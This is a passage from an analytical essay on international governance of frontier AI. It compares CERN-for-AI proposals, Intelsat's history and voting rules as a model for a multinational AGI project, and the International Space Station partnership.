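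That is a good argument for funding unusual research, but it weakens the case for buying 200,000 superchips at the start. A laboratory could test several ideas on a smaller scale and buy more hardware once one worked. CFG answers that researchers won't come without a lot of compute, and that Europe would fall further behind if it tried the ideas one at a time.

Juijn and colleagues also suggest that if the research failed, the institution could rent out its computers. But Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years. Replacing the chips and connections on that schedule would cost about €4.5 billion a year. Including staff, energy and operations, keeping the institution at its original size would cost nearly €7 billion a year, around five times what CERN's members pay.

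### Brundage's pooled civilian project

Brundage thinks neither a company seeking profit nor a government pursuing its own interests should develop the most dangerous AI, because everyone would share the risk. He also gives two practical reasons for merging rival projects. The best security engineers and safety researchers are spread across competing organisations, so each helps only one of them. And a merged project with a large lead could stop to fix a safety problem without losing first place, an argument Aschenbrenner also makes for an American project.

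Brundage's plan has four overlapping steps. Members would first develop chips and data centres that meet level 5 of RAND's security scale. They would then test one another's models, share safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. They would pool their computing, engineers and secret methods only after that, to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would spread the benefits, for example through remote access and the release of weaker models.

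The sequence is sensible. A project that combined everyone's best methods before it could protect them would be doing a thief's work for him.

Members would start by raising their contributions in turn. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first would then go to 3%. Companies could also sign commitments that take effect only when enough others join. Brundage hopes no one would have to take a large risk all at once.

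This works better for compute than for knowledge, because a company whose partners leave can take back its chips but not a training method it has shared. Even with compute, if five equal companies each pledged more than a sixth of what they had, the joint project would be larger than what any one of them had left. From then on, each company would be helping to build something that could make its own products obsolete. It would want to know who owned the commercial rights, and Brundage admits that he ran out of energy before working that out.

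Brundage wants the United States to join early and preferably lead. Its closest intelligence partners would help with security, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter because of their place in the chip supply chain. China's inclusion could not be delayed for long, given its strength in AI and the importance of Taiwan's chip factories. Brundage acknowledges that trust between the United States and China is very low, but argues that both want to avoid a catastrophe and that an open effort on security might let both take part.

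AI companies might join to avoid harsh regulation or nationalisation, or for the prestige, and chipmakers might join because they expect sales. AI company leaders' support for pacing the development of frontier AI doesn't show that their companies would give up control of their best models.

A single project could put enormous power in a few hands. To reduce this risk, Brundage proposes centralising the computing but spreading out the decisions. The riskiest choices would need approval from more parties, the public would help write the rules for the AI's behaviour, and randomly chosen people might make some decisions. CERN combines one site with control by many governments. But voting rules protect the members only if the host government can't seize the machines, a danger that MAGIC's single site would also face.

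Brundage accepts that his plan resembles the Baruch Plan and might fail in the same way. He sees two differences: AI began in companies, not in a military programme, and making advanced chips depends on equipment from a single Dutch company, ASML. This dependence would give members leverage over outsiders, but using it against China would raise the same suspicions as MAGIC's limits on chip supplies. He is also unsure what to do about military uses, which a ban like CERN's would not prevent.

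### What the European Commission has set up

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed in 2024 that Europe pool its resources in an AI research council, as it had done with CERN. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 she said, "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva", and announced €200 billion in investment, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*.

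The Commission has since applied the CERN comparison to AI Gigafactories, which are very large data centres, and to AI for Science, which is mostly a set of research grants. Koukoulopoulos reports that the Commission has called for bids to build up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion more expected from other sources. Split evenly among seven sites, that comes to about €4.3 billion each, around a sixth of CFG's capital budget. It is still far more than the EU's earlier AI Factories offered. Petropoulos and colleagues calculate that one factory's spending limit would buy only about 5,000 GB200 superchips.

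Hoos, who chairs a confederation of European AI laboratories called CAIRNE, and Irgens, who helps to chair it, accuse the Commission of playing with words. They think CERN worked because it rests on a treaty, takes only public money and is independent of industry and of bodies such as the Commission. They also credit its stable funding, a council that includes scientists as well as officials, and a single main site from which visiting researchers carry knowledge home. They argue that neither of the Commission's programmes looks anything like this.

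The CERN name doesn't fit the European Commission's initiative well. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic and that the initiative was normally for EU countries. Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might therefore have no part in it. Europe could still benefit from the data centres, particularly if its companies and universities would otherwise rent computing power from American firms.

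Hoos and Irgens overstate the historical parallel too. They write that CERN's founders saw that Europe had to master atomic technology to be independent, but CERN avoided work on reactors and fusion. CERN's next collider may also depend partly on private donors.

Scientists who propose a new laboratory have an interest in the outcome. CERN's founders did too, and they used the prospect of an American lead to raise money. Hoos and Irgens represent researchers who might work at the institution they want, and Koukoulopoulos would use the one he proposes. Governments should still listen to them because they know what research needs, but they are less reliable judges of whether public money would do more good elsewhere.

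### AI for science

Koukoulopoulos published his proposal on 17 September 2026 as a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. OpenAI had recently announced that it had used a model that the public could not buy to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians were arguing over how the company had obtained and released the result.

He has several objections to leaving the best AI with a few companies. Researchers may need to work with confidential data, and they worry that unpublished ideas they type into a system could later help somebody else. Companies want spectacular results quickly, while mathematicians also need to check a proof, understand why it works and give credit. A few people with access to unreleased models can get ahead of everyone else. Julia Stadlmann spent two years on the first improvement in over a decade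 to a record about gaps between prime numbers, and AI-assisted efforts surpassed it within days.

Public computers could protect confidentiality fairly cheaply. A university consortium could run a model with published weights on its own machines, and no company would see what its researchers typed. Equal access to the best AI would cost far more, because it would require training a public model as good as the companies' private ones. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to AI computing, which would support a valuable service for scientists but not a frontier developer.

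Unlike a CERN for AI in the larger sense, Koukoulopoulos's proposal would not intervene in the race between companies. It offers no way to slow them down or control dangerous models. That makes it much easier to start, and governments could judge it by whether researchers found it useful.

CERN itself has taken a smaller step. On 15 October 2026, it announced a statement of intent with Mistral, the French AI company, to develop a "Large Physics Model". The model would learn from billions of simulated proton collisions and help physicists identify particles, notice unexpected signals and assess designs for future detectors. Physicists now use a chain of specialised programs for much of this work. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that the model is called Flare and that the partners disclosed no budget or timetable.

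This project applies AI to CERN's own physics and involves no new treaty, member states or shared control over frontier AI. The model will train on collision data instead of text, so it should raise few of the security problems of a general-purpose system. CERN says the physics community will be able to share the resulting abilities. That fits CERN's tradition of open science and shows that the tradition can continue in AI when the application is narrow enough.

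### Where the comparison with CERN strains

CERN must publish its research, while a frontier project would have to hide its weights and probably some of its methods. Brundage's best reply is that a project can guard its weights without being secret in general. It could publish its safety rules, let outside scientists study its models and disclose who has authority over them. He also suggests trying compartmentalisation, which would limit which staff know which training methods, though he worries that this could make outsiders trust the project less. He is probably right that the project needn't be as secretive as Los Alamos, but non-members would still learn much less from it than they do from CERN.

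A safety laboratory would face the opposite difficulty, because the secrets it needed would belong to the companies. Chatham House points out that companies have reason to withhold data and design details, and that giving a central institution copies of their models could make theft easier. Outside evaluators could instead work inside the companies, under the September 2026 promise to let them do so. They would be closer to the newest models than staff in a separate laboratory, but they would depend on the companies' goodwill. A laboratory with government backing might be harder to turn away.

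CERN's members keep track of their share of supply contracts. Because AI has commercial value, members of an AI institution would also argue about profits and about which country's firms got the best models first. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, propose paying dividends to shareholders from the sale of successful models. That might persuade governments to invest, but an institution that needed licence fees would have a reason to release a model before its safety work was finished. CFG's independent boards would help only if member governments were willing to lose income on the boards' advice.

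Britain's reluctance to pool its fusion research is a less worrying precedent for CFG's plan than for Brundage's. None of CFG's proposed members controls a leading AI developer, so they would have fairly little to give up. Brundage's plan depends on the leading countries and companies joining, and they have the most to lose by sharing.

CERN's treaty took effect almost five years after the organization was first proposed. Petropoulos and colleagues would save time by using a Joint Undertaking, an existing type of EU body that can combine public and private money. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, became operational ten months after the Commission proposed it. But a Joint Undertaking depends on EU institutions, so it would be less independent than the treaty-based body Hoos and Irgens want. A government could reasonably start with a Joint Undertaking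 and negotiate a treaty later, as long as the first agreement didn't promise the temporary body permanent funding.

Computing capacity might grow faster than a collider. Chatham House notes that AI chips and servers are modular, so an institution can add more over time. Decisions could still be slow, and Brundage warns that a member with a secret AI project might even vote for delay to give itself time to catch up.

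Recruitment may be harder than any of this. CERN can attract physicists because nobody else has its collider, but an AI researcher who wants powerful computers can choose from several employers. CFG budgets an average of €500,000 per employee, which is generous for a public body, but Juijn and colleagues report that leading companies offer top researchers millions of dollars in equity. EuroHPC had only 36 staff after a recruitment drive fell short of its target, although Petropoulos and colleagues blame some problems of this kind on hiring restrictions that EuroHPC chose to adopt.

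Proponents reply that pay isn't the only thing that attracts talent. Britain's AI Safety Institute drew well-known researchers by letting them build something new inside government, and Hoos has called a CERN for AI a "beacon" for talent. A laboratory with a clear public purpose would probably appeal to many safety researchers, but it would struggle more to hire engineers who can run very large training jobs, because the companies need them most and would pay to keep them.

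### Whether a treaty should come first

A joint project doesn't by itself stop anyone outside it from racing. If Europe built a competitor to the American companies, it would add one more developer at or near the frontier. Even Brundage's project would begin while other countries were free to continue on their own. That is the argument for first negotiating a treaty that limits dangerous training and includes a way to check compliance. Governments could then decide whether they still wanted a joint project.

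Monitoring compute offers the best chance of verifying compliance with a treaty. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because authorities can detect it, count it and restrict access to it, and because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. The same properties would help a joint project detect secret rivals. But a treaty would share MAGIC's weakness, because inspectors who find a data centre still can't easily tell what its owner is training there.

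Brundage would answer that waiting for a treaty could leave the companies racing for years, and that early cooperation might produce the trust and technology a treaty needs. The two sides disagree less about what to do now than this suggests. His first step includes tamper-proof identifiers for chips, devices that report the chips' location and data centres that are hard to steal from. Treaty inspectors would want most of the same equipment. Governments could fund this work together without first agreeing to merge their AI projects, and without giving any member a more capable model.

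## Intelsat and its use as a model for an AGI project

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, sold capacity for telephone calls and television between continents, so its members had to divide profits. CERN's members have never had to do this because CERN has nothing to sell. The United States was far ahead in satellite technology, but it shared ownership of Intelsat with its allies while keeping most of the votes.

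### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned a global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats an AT&T monopoly as the likely alternative to Intelsat. AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so a network needs many of them, as well as expensive ground stations. A satellite about 22,300 miles up stays over one spot because it circles as fast as the Earth turns. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) says that three of these cover nearly everywhere except the poles. Their simpler ground stations suited poorer countries. But most calls ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone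 else.

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The answer, relayed by Lyndon Johnson, was a Moon landing and a global satellite system. The Americans already led in communications satellites, so the satellite system could be a quick victory. Officials also hoped the system would keep developing countries from turning communist, spread American culture there and draw their economies away from the former colonial powers. They disliked monopolies and did not want a telephone company conducting diplomacy. No ally had pressed for a share, and the United States committed itself before consulting any.

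The United States could build and launch the satellites alone, but it needed foreign partners to connect international calls. Each call required a ground station at both ends, and other governments decided who could build one on their soil. They also voted in the body that allocated radio frequencies. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) therefore called some European participation desirable for a commercially viable system.

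Forethought adds that the armed forces wanted geostationary satellites. Records published by the US State Department make this doubtful, at least for 1964. At that time, the Pentagon's own design used medium-altitude satellites, and Congressman Chet Holifield warned President Johnson that a commercial geostationary system would not meet military specifications.

### COMSAT and the 1964 agreement

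In August 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a private company with the public task of setting up a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers got half its shares and the public got the other half. Each group had six directors, and the president appointed three more. AT&T could therefore invest in the system without owning it. COMSAT's first share sale, in June 1964, raised $200 million, or about $2 billion today.

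COMSAT wanted to negotiate with European countries one at a time, but they insisted on negotiating together. Abram Chayes reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that Britain and France considered the political stake "enormous" and that COMSAT's attitude was irritating the Europeans. The Americans in turn insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight, and kept the talks out of the UN, where the Soviet Union might cause delays and developing countries would probably want one vote per country.

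Intelsat's interim agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964 (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). A committee of members governed the system, and COMSAT managed it under the committee's policies. Each member's quota, based on its estimated share of international telephone traffic, determined its payments, share of ownership and votes. Long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted towards the American quota. Of the estimated $200 million cost, the United States owed $122 million, Britain $16.8 million and the Vatican $100,000. Users paid for satellite capacity, and these charges repaid the members' capital, with a profit, in proportion to their quotas.

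COMSAT bought the satellites from other companies through competitive bidding, and the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. The agreement required both to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread work among members in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. This fair-return rule was weaker than CERN's, which lets a firm from a poorly balanced country match a cheaper rival's price.

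Intelsat members could use inventions from its contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system, and the rule excluded anything to do with launchers. Forethought's claim that members got free access to all inventions is therefore too broad. The United States shared satellite technology but kept launcher technology, the most dangerous part, to itself, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead.

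Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965. COMSAT had ordered it before the members signed an agreement. The agreement set a target of basic global coverage in late 1967, and Intelsat achieved it in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

### Counting the votes

The committee was supposed to seek unanimity and usually reached it. Otherwise, a simple majority of votes settled ordinary business. Fourteen kinds of major decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. That member was the United States, so it needed at least 12.5 votes from other members.

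New members could take up to 17% of the votes, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion to make room. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5%, but these figures don't fit together:

60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9

The annex to the agreement lists the American quota as 61.0:

61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6

So 60.1% is probably a slip. With 50.6% the United States could win any ordinary vote alone, while with 49.9% the other members could have outvoted it together. It could veto major decisions with either share, because the others could have passed one without it only if they held 12.5 more votes than it did, which would have required the American share to fall to 43.75%.

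The agreement also set a lower threshold for decisions on building the first global system. If the committee had not agreed after sixty days on the type of satellite, or on a budget item, contract or launch, 8.5 votes from others were enough. The table applies both thresholds to the founding quotas.

| Members voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough at 12.5? | Enough at 8.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
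| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| Britain and Canada | 12.15 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

The lower threshold was clearly chosen with care. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly the 8.5 votes needed, so with the support of all three, the United States could wait sixty days and go ahead without any Europeans. If even one of the three sided with a united Europe, the proposal failed.

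The fifteen European founders had 30.5 votes between them. Under the higher threshold they could block any major decision by voting together, because the United States could then win only 8.5 votes from other countries. Britain, France and West Germany had 20.6 votes and could not block a decision without help from smaller countries.

Formally, Europe's power to block major decisions did not last. New members reduced every founder's votes, but the 12.5-vote threshold stayed the same. Once countries outside Europe had joined with about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could win a major decision with them, Canada, Australia and Japan. If these newcomers held the full 17%, they could supply the 12.5 votes by themselves. They might have sided with Europe instead, but Forethought's statement that major decisions needed some European support was certain to hold only at the beginning.

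### From American control to privatisation

The Europeans accepted these terms because they were temporary. The State Department recognised in its position paper that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on launchers. It expected Europe to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim one. The agreement required the American government to call a conference on permanent terms, which it did in February 1969. The members hoped to have a new agreement in force by January 1970, but it did not take effect until February 1973.

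The new agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. Each country had one vote in an assembly, which sat alongside a board of governors whose membership depended on members' shares. The agreement also allowed regional satellite systems under a set procedure, although the United States had wanted to keep them forbidden.

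The United States gave up formal control while it still had considerable power. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979, and a 1965 presidential directive had banned American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. According to the US State Department, an American negotiator later told a European minister that Washington could not promise in advance to launch a satellite that Intelsat had opposed. But an American rocket did launch a regional satellite for France and West Germany in 1974.

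COMSAT, a private company, cast the United States' votes in Intelsat, but the government could tell it how to vote. The company was sometimes more accommodating than the government. Papers in the US National Archives describe officials discussing how to instruct it to vote on a European regional satellite. A COMSAT executive recommended voting for the proposal, and an official was inclined to disagree.

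Intelsat then lost some business to domestic satellites in the 1970s and more to regional systems in the 1980s. American challengers appeared in 1983, led by Orion, a company that *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson) described as having "no satellites and no known customers". President Reagan permitted competition the following year, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. In *INTELSAT* (1995), Wear, Intelsat's general counsel, wrote that telecommunications no longer needed government patronage.

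Intelsat's rules required it to charge every country the same prices, so competition in rich countries also lowered prices in poor ones. But rich countries no longer needed the organisation, and after the Cold War the United States had less interest in winning over poorer ones. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. An intergovernmental body, ITSO, still has 149 member states and monitors whether the company meets its public-service obligations.

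### Forethought's design for an AGI project

Forethought concludes from this history that a multilateral project for a commercially and strategically important technology is possible, and that it can serve the leading country better than acting alone. Because Intelsat began with interim terms among a few allies, it took only two years to get from the Act to the agreement. Weighted votes kept the United States in charge while giving others some influence. The project also steered the technology towards satellites that served poorer countries, as an AGI project might steer AI towards safer uses.

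Intelsat is good evidence that such an arrangement can work when the leader wants partners. It is weaker evidence about whether a leader would want them for AGI, because international satellite communications required ground stations in other countries, while an AI model can work without foreign facilities. Access to chips, researchers and foreign markets could give the United States a reason to share, but a less direct one.

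Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) later based a design on Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would have to stop any training of models with more than 10^27 operations outside the project, unless the project approved the training and checked that the model could not substantially automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Reaching it in a month would take about a million H100 chips, compared with a thousand for MAGIC's, so the higher limit would affect far fewer data centres.

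The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% between them, and later investors up to 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that agreed not to train frontier models and did not attack members.

A simple majority would decide most matters, so the United States could run the project day to day. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on its values, deploying a model, releasing its weights and enforcing the treaty. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), limiting foreign influence to a few decisions should make the plan more acceptable to the United States and less bureaucratic.

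The two-thirds voting requirement may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Together, the founders hold 67% of the equity, just enough to pass a major decision. But companies can buy equity without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23% that is for sale and only the remaining shares counted as votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could meet the requirement alone. Forethought probably doesn't intend this, since the draft gives the United States 52% of the votes, but a treaty would have to make that clear.

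The second requirement, that at least six of the nine founders agree, is a real check in either case, because any four of America's eight partners could block a major decision. The partners would have more lasting protection on those decisions than the Europeans had at Intelsat, because admitting new members would not weaken it. But the list of major decisions does not include starting a training run, or using a model inside the project to speed up AI research, unless that counts as deployment. The partners could be left voting on whether to release a system that the United States had already built and was using. They would have some say through a safety policy for scaling up AI, which a supermajority must approve.

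The plan offers countries in good standing a share of profits, paid access to models, trade in AI products and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. These countries would receive 10% of the profits, half divided equally among them and half according to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion and about 190 countries qualified, each would receive roughly $260 million from the equal half, plus about $6 per person from the other half. Together, these payments would be a lot of money for a very small country but not for India.

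The weights would be encrypted, with parts distributed among the nine founders, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock them. One way to do this is Shamir's Secret Sharing, which hides the decryption key in a randomly chosen polynomial of degree five and gives each country one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five leave every possible key equally likely. This protects a stored model well. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them.

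Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. All would have kill switches that every founder's leaders could access. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version with further footnotes, concedes that the United States might plausibly refuse this. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own if it thinks others are cheating. In the same footnotes, the author describes becoming more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe. Forethought doesn't plan to develop the idea further, and elsewhere it tentatively argues against merging Western AGI projects.

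### Armies and companies

Intelsat stayed civilian only after a dispute over military use. In early 1964 the Pentagon wanted to reserve about half of COMSAT's planned system for government use. Chayes reported that European officials called this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria said they could not take part. President Johnson's telecommunications and science advisers also favoured a separate military system, and the armed forces eventually used their own satellites.

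An AGI project could not separate the two uses so easily, because the same model could serve both. Forethought suggests keeping the membership small and trusted, and hopes that AI could monitor the models for military use. Its draft does not list military use as a separate major decision. Partners who wanted a say over it should insist on adding it, since the United States could otherwise argue that an ordinary majority was enough.

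Private companies would also be harder to bring in than AT&T was. AT&T needed a government rocket to launch anything, while AI companies own or rent the computers they need. Forethought's project would hire one or more of these companies and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. A satellite maker that lost an Intelsat contract could bid for the next one, but an AI company that lost this contract would have to stop building models that can automate AI research, which Anthropic treats as the core of its business plan. Companies could buy equity as compensation, as the carriers did in COMSAT, but they would want a good price.

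The cost might deter governments too. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and it admits that investing this much in one project might be politically difficult. The eight smaller founders would owe about $150 billion of that, or nearly $19 billion each on average.

### Allies, China and a member with AGI

In the 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, realised they could not, and negotiated with America for the best terms available. The eight partners in Forethought's plan would be in a stronger position because some of them supply equipment needed to make advanced chips. They could threaten to withhold it, to supply China instead, or to stop their citizens from working on American AI.

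Such threats would be most useful early on. An embargo would slow the next generation of data centres, but the chips already installed in America would keep running. The project would also depend on Taiwan's chip factories without giving Taiwan a founder's vote. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, though Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei".

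China would be invited to join after the founders had written the rules. The United States treated the Soviet Union in much the same way. Washington first proposed satellite talks in February 1963, and Moscow accepted a year later. Chayes then recommended waiting until June 1964, when negotiations with Europe would be far enough along to minimize the "risks of Soviet participation". At the talks in Geneva, Soviet delegates objected to basing American control on telephone traffic and to letting the committee set terms for countries that joined later. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

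Intersputnik stayed small and did Intelsat little harm. A Chinese AGI project outside the agreement would do much more damage, because Forethought wants the joint project to have a monopoly so that its members can slow down without losing their lead. The plan offers China frontier chips and a share of the profits if it joins, and threatens to cut it out of AI-related trade if it keeps training frontier models. These terms might persuade a country with no AI industry, but China already has its own developers and would give up much more by joining.

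The hardest problem is holding the United States to the agreement once it has AGI. Like Intelsat, the project would begin on interim terms, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Europe could accept a weak position and negotiate a better one later. AGI might instead make the leader stronger every year, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then have less reason to trade away later influence.

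The United States honoured its commitment to renegotiate Intelsat, which is encouraging given that its secret wartime promises had failed to protect Britain's access to atomic information in 1946. But by the 1970s the United States had already achieved most of what it wanted from the satellites, and it still needed other countries' ground stations. A government with AGI might need its partners for very little. If the United States broke an AGI agreement, its partners could shut down the half of the project's computers on their territory, but it would keep the other half and any weights already decrypted there. So the partners would do better to settle the permanent terms before training began.

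## The International Space Station

The partners in the International Space Station need one another to keep it working, much as Intelsat's members needed one another to connect telephone calls. American solar panels supply most of the station's electricity, and Russian engines provide most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit. The first parts went up in 1998, and the partnership has since survived two Russian invasions of Ukraine. Anyone who hopes the United States and China could build AI together has reason to ask whether mutual dependence explains why the partnership has lasted.

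### How Russia came to join

President Reagan announced in 1984 that the United States would build a permanently crewed station, later called Freedom, and the Americans invited Europe, Japan and Canada to take part, according to HuffPost Greece's *ISS*. NASA expected to spend about $8 billion. Negotiations began in 1986, and at first the United States wanted a separate agreement with each partner. Its delegation had to visit one capital after another, asking each government to accept what it had just conceded to the last. Ferrazzani and Farand, who work for the European Space Agency (ESA) and saw the negotiations, suggest in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* that a project's leader may prefer separate talks because they are easier to control. The partners objected to separate agreements, and in September 1988 everyone signed a single one.

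By 1993 NASA had redesigned the station several times and spent more than its original estimate without launching anything. That June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against cancelling the programme.

President Clinton's new administration was already considering bringing in Russia, which had years of experience keeping crews in orbit on its Salyut and Mir stations. Officials hoped to save about $2 billion. They also wanted to support Boris Yeltsin's government and feared that unpaid Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills to countries such as Iran. NASA agreed to pay Russia $400 million for early joint work, including American stays on Mir, and Russia agreed to limit a sale of rocket technology to India. A year later the House rejected cancellation again, by 278 to 155. Russia's involvement had given supporters a foreign-policy argument, although the jobs the station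 created in many congressional districts must have helped too.

An American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975, and two years later the two governments agreed to study flights of the American Space Shuttle to a Salyut station. Aoki (2014), in *Analysis of the Legal Instruments Operating the ISS*, describes how that plan collapsed. American officials worried about giving away technology, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and in 1982 the United States let the underlying agreement end as a sanction. A new agreement in 1992 dealt with some of the earlier problems by adding rules on intellectual property and making each side's work subject to its available funds.

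Russia's entry to the station took fifteen rounds of negotiation between April 1994 and December 1996. The partners had meant to make only essential changes to the 1988 agreement, but it had no procedure for admitting new partners, and they ended up replacing it. The partners under the new agreement of January 1998 are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states.

### Three layers of agreement

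Governments signed the top layer, the intergovernmental agreement, because the station would cost billions, had no fixed end date and raised questions that no space agency could settle, such as whose criminal law applies in orbit. Beneath it are four memoranda of understanding, each between NASA and one other partner. The third layer is made up of implementing arrangements, which fill in the details of the memoranda, and NASA must be a party to every one. Ferrazzani and Farand compare this structure to a wheel with NASA as the hub. For example, ESA and the Russian agency Roscosmos have no memorandum with each other, so their obligations to each other run through NASA.

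The United States treated the top agreement as an executive agreement, which, unlike a treaty, did not need the Senate's approval. Its negotiators therefore had to avoid any promise that would have required Congress to change the law. Other countries took much longer to approve the agreement. In the meantime, most of the governments signed a one-page arrangement promising to follow it as far as their own laws allowed. The 1998 agreement took effect for Europe only in 2007, so Europe took part for nine years almost entirely under that arrangement.

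The agreement makes the United States the lead partner, responsible for overall management and coordination. The agencies try to decide by consensus in joint boards. If they cannot agree in time, the NASA official who chairs the board can decide. There are no weighted votes like Intelsat's, and on paper the smaller partners have little protection when consensus fails.

The other partners' main protection is control over what they supply. In the 1980s the United States was ready to apply its own law to the whole station, but the others resisted for months, so each partner keeps jurisdiction over its own modules and personnel. The Europeans also insisted on the words "genuine partnership". On Spacelab, an earlier laboratory they had built that flew inside the Shuttle, ESA had lost control of its schedule and budget because NASA had the power to demand changes. But Ferrazzani and Farand concede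 that the United States, as lead partner, can still impose technical requirements on the others, along with the cost of meeting them.

The partners also avoided agreeing on a definition of "peaceful purposes". In letters exchanged when they signed, they accepted that each could apply its own definition in its own laboratory and refuse another partner's experiment.

Under a mutual waiver of liability, partners and their contractors give up most claims against one another for damage from station work. The exceptions include deliberate misconduct, and an injured person can still sue. Without the waiver, a small partner whose module caused an accident might have owed the others for the entire station. The waiver also makes partners bear losses they did not cause. The breakup of the Shuttle *Columbia* in February 2003 set construction back and raised every partner's costs for almost three years.

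Partners must share the technical data that the others need to connect the station's parts and operate them safely. A partner can restrict how others use proprietary or export-controlled design data, and it never has to hand over anything that its own laws forbid it to share. Patent law treats an invention made in a module as if it had been made in the territory of the partner that registered the module. The European states registered the Columbus laboratory as a group, so the agreement makes a licence from one of them valid in the others and bars a patent owner from suing over the same infringement in several of them.

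### Paying with equipment and services

Each partner pays for what it contributes, and the agreement encourages partners to settle debts through contributions in kind instead of cash. The memoranda set each partner's share of the laboratory space and of common resources such as electricity and crew time. Russia keeps the use of its own modules. The others divide the rest as follows:

| Partner | Common resources | American laboratory | European laboratory | Japanese laboratory |
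|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% | 97.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Japan | 12.8% | – | – | 51% |
| Europe | 8.3% | – | 51% | – |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Europe and Japan gave up almost half of the laboratories they had built because a laboratory is useless without power, cooling and a crew, and the United States supplies most of these. Canada contributed the station's robotic arm and gets a small share of everything. The partners also use these shares to divide the common running costs. Europe's share is 8.3 percent, so it would owe $83 million if those costs came to $1 billion. For years it paid by sending up cargo on its own spacecraft, and later by building part of NASA's Orion capsule.

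Europe also had to get its Columbus laboratory into orbit, and only the Shuttle could carry it. In 1997, NASA agreed to launch Columbus in exchange for two connecting modules from ESA that NASA would otherwise have had to buy. The first module reached the station in October 2007, Columbus followed in February 2008, and the second module arrived two years later. European taxpayers therefore paid for the launch by funding work in European factories, which was far easier to defend at home than a payment to NASA.

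Barter is awkward, though, because the two sides have to agree what a launch is worth in modules, and a partner can settle a debt only with things its industry makes. Partners also trade rights of use through letters outside the three layers. Ferrazzani and Farand say the legal status of these letters is uncertain, although this has caused no serious trouble.

Partners that barter with each other can still argue internally about money. When France signed in 1998, it declared that it would not pay more than it had originally committed. The Europeans spent a year debating whether this counted as a reservation to the agreement, and in the end France subscribed less to one part of ESA's programme. This didn't affect the other partners, because ESA had to deliver what Europe owed however its members divided the cost.

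### Whether dependence kept the partners together

Russia's lack of money first tested the partnership. The Russian module Zvezda was to provide the early crews' living quarters and the engines for keeping the station in orbit. NASA had expected it in 1998, but the Russian government failed to pay the builders on time, and it arrived in July 2000. The station's first two modules orbited empty in the meantime. NASA paid Russia more money and started building a substitute for the engines. The United States had joined with Russia partly to save time and money, but depending on Russia delayed the station and added to NASA's costs.

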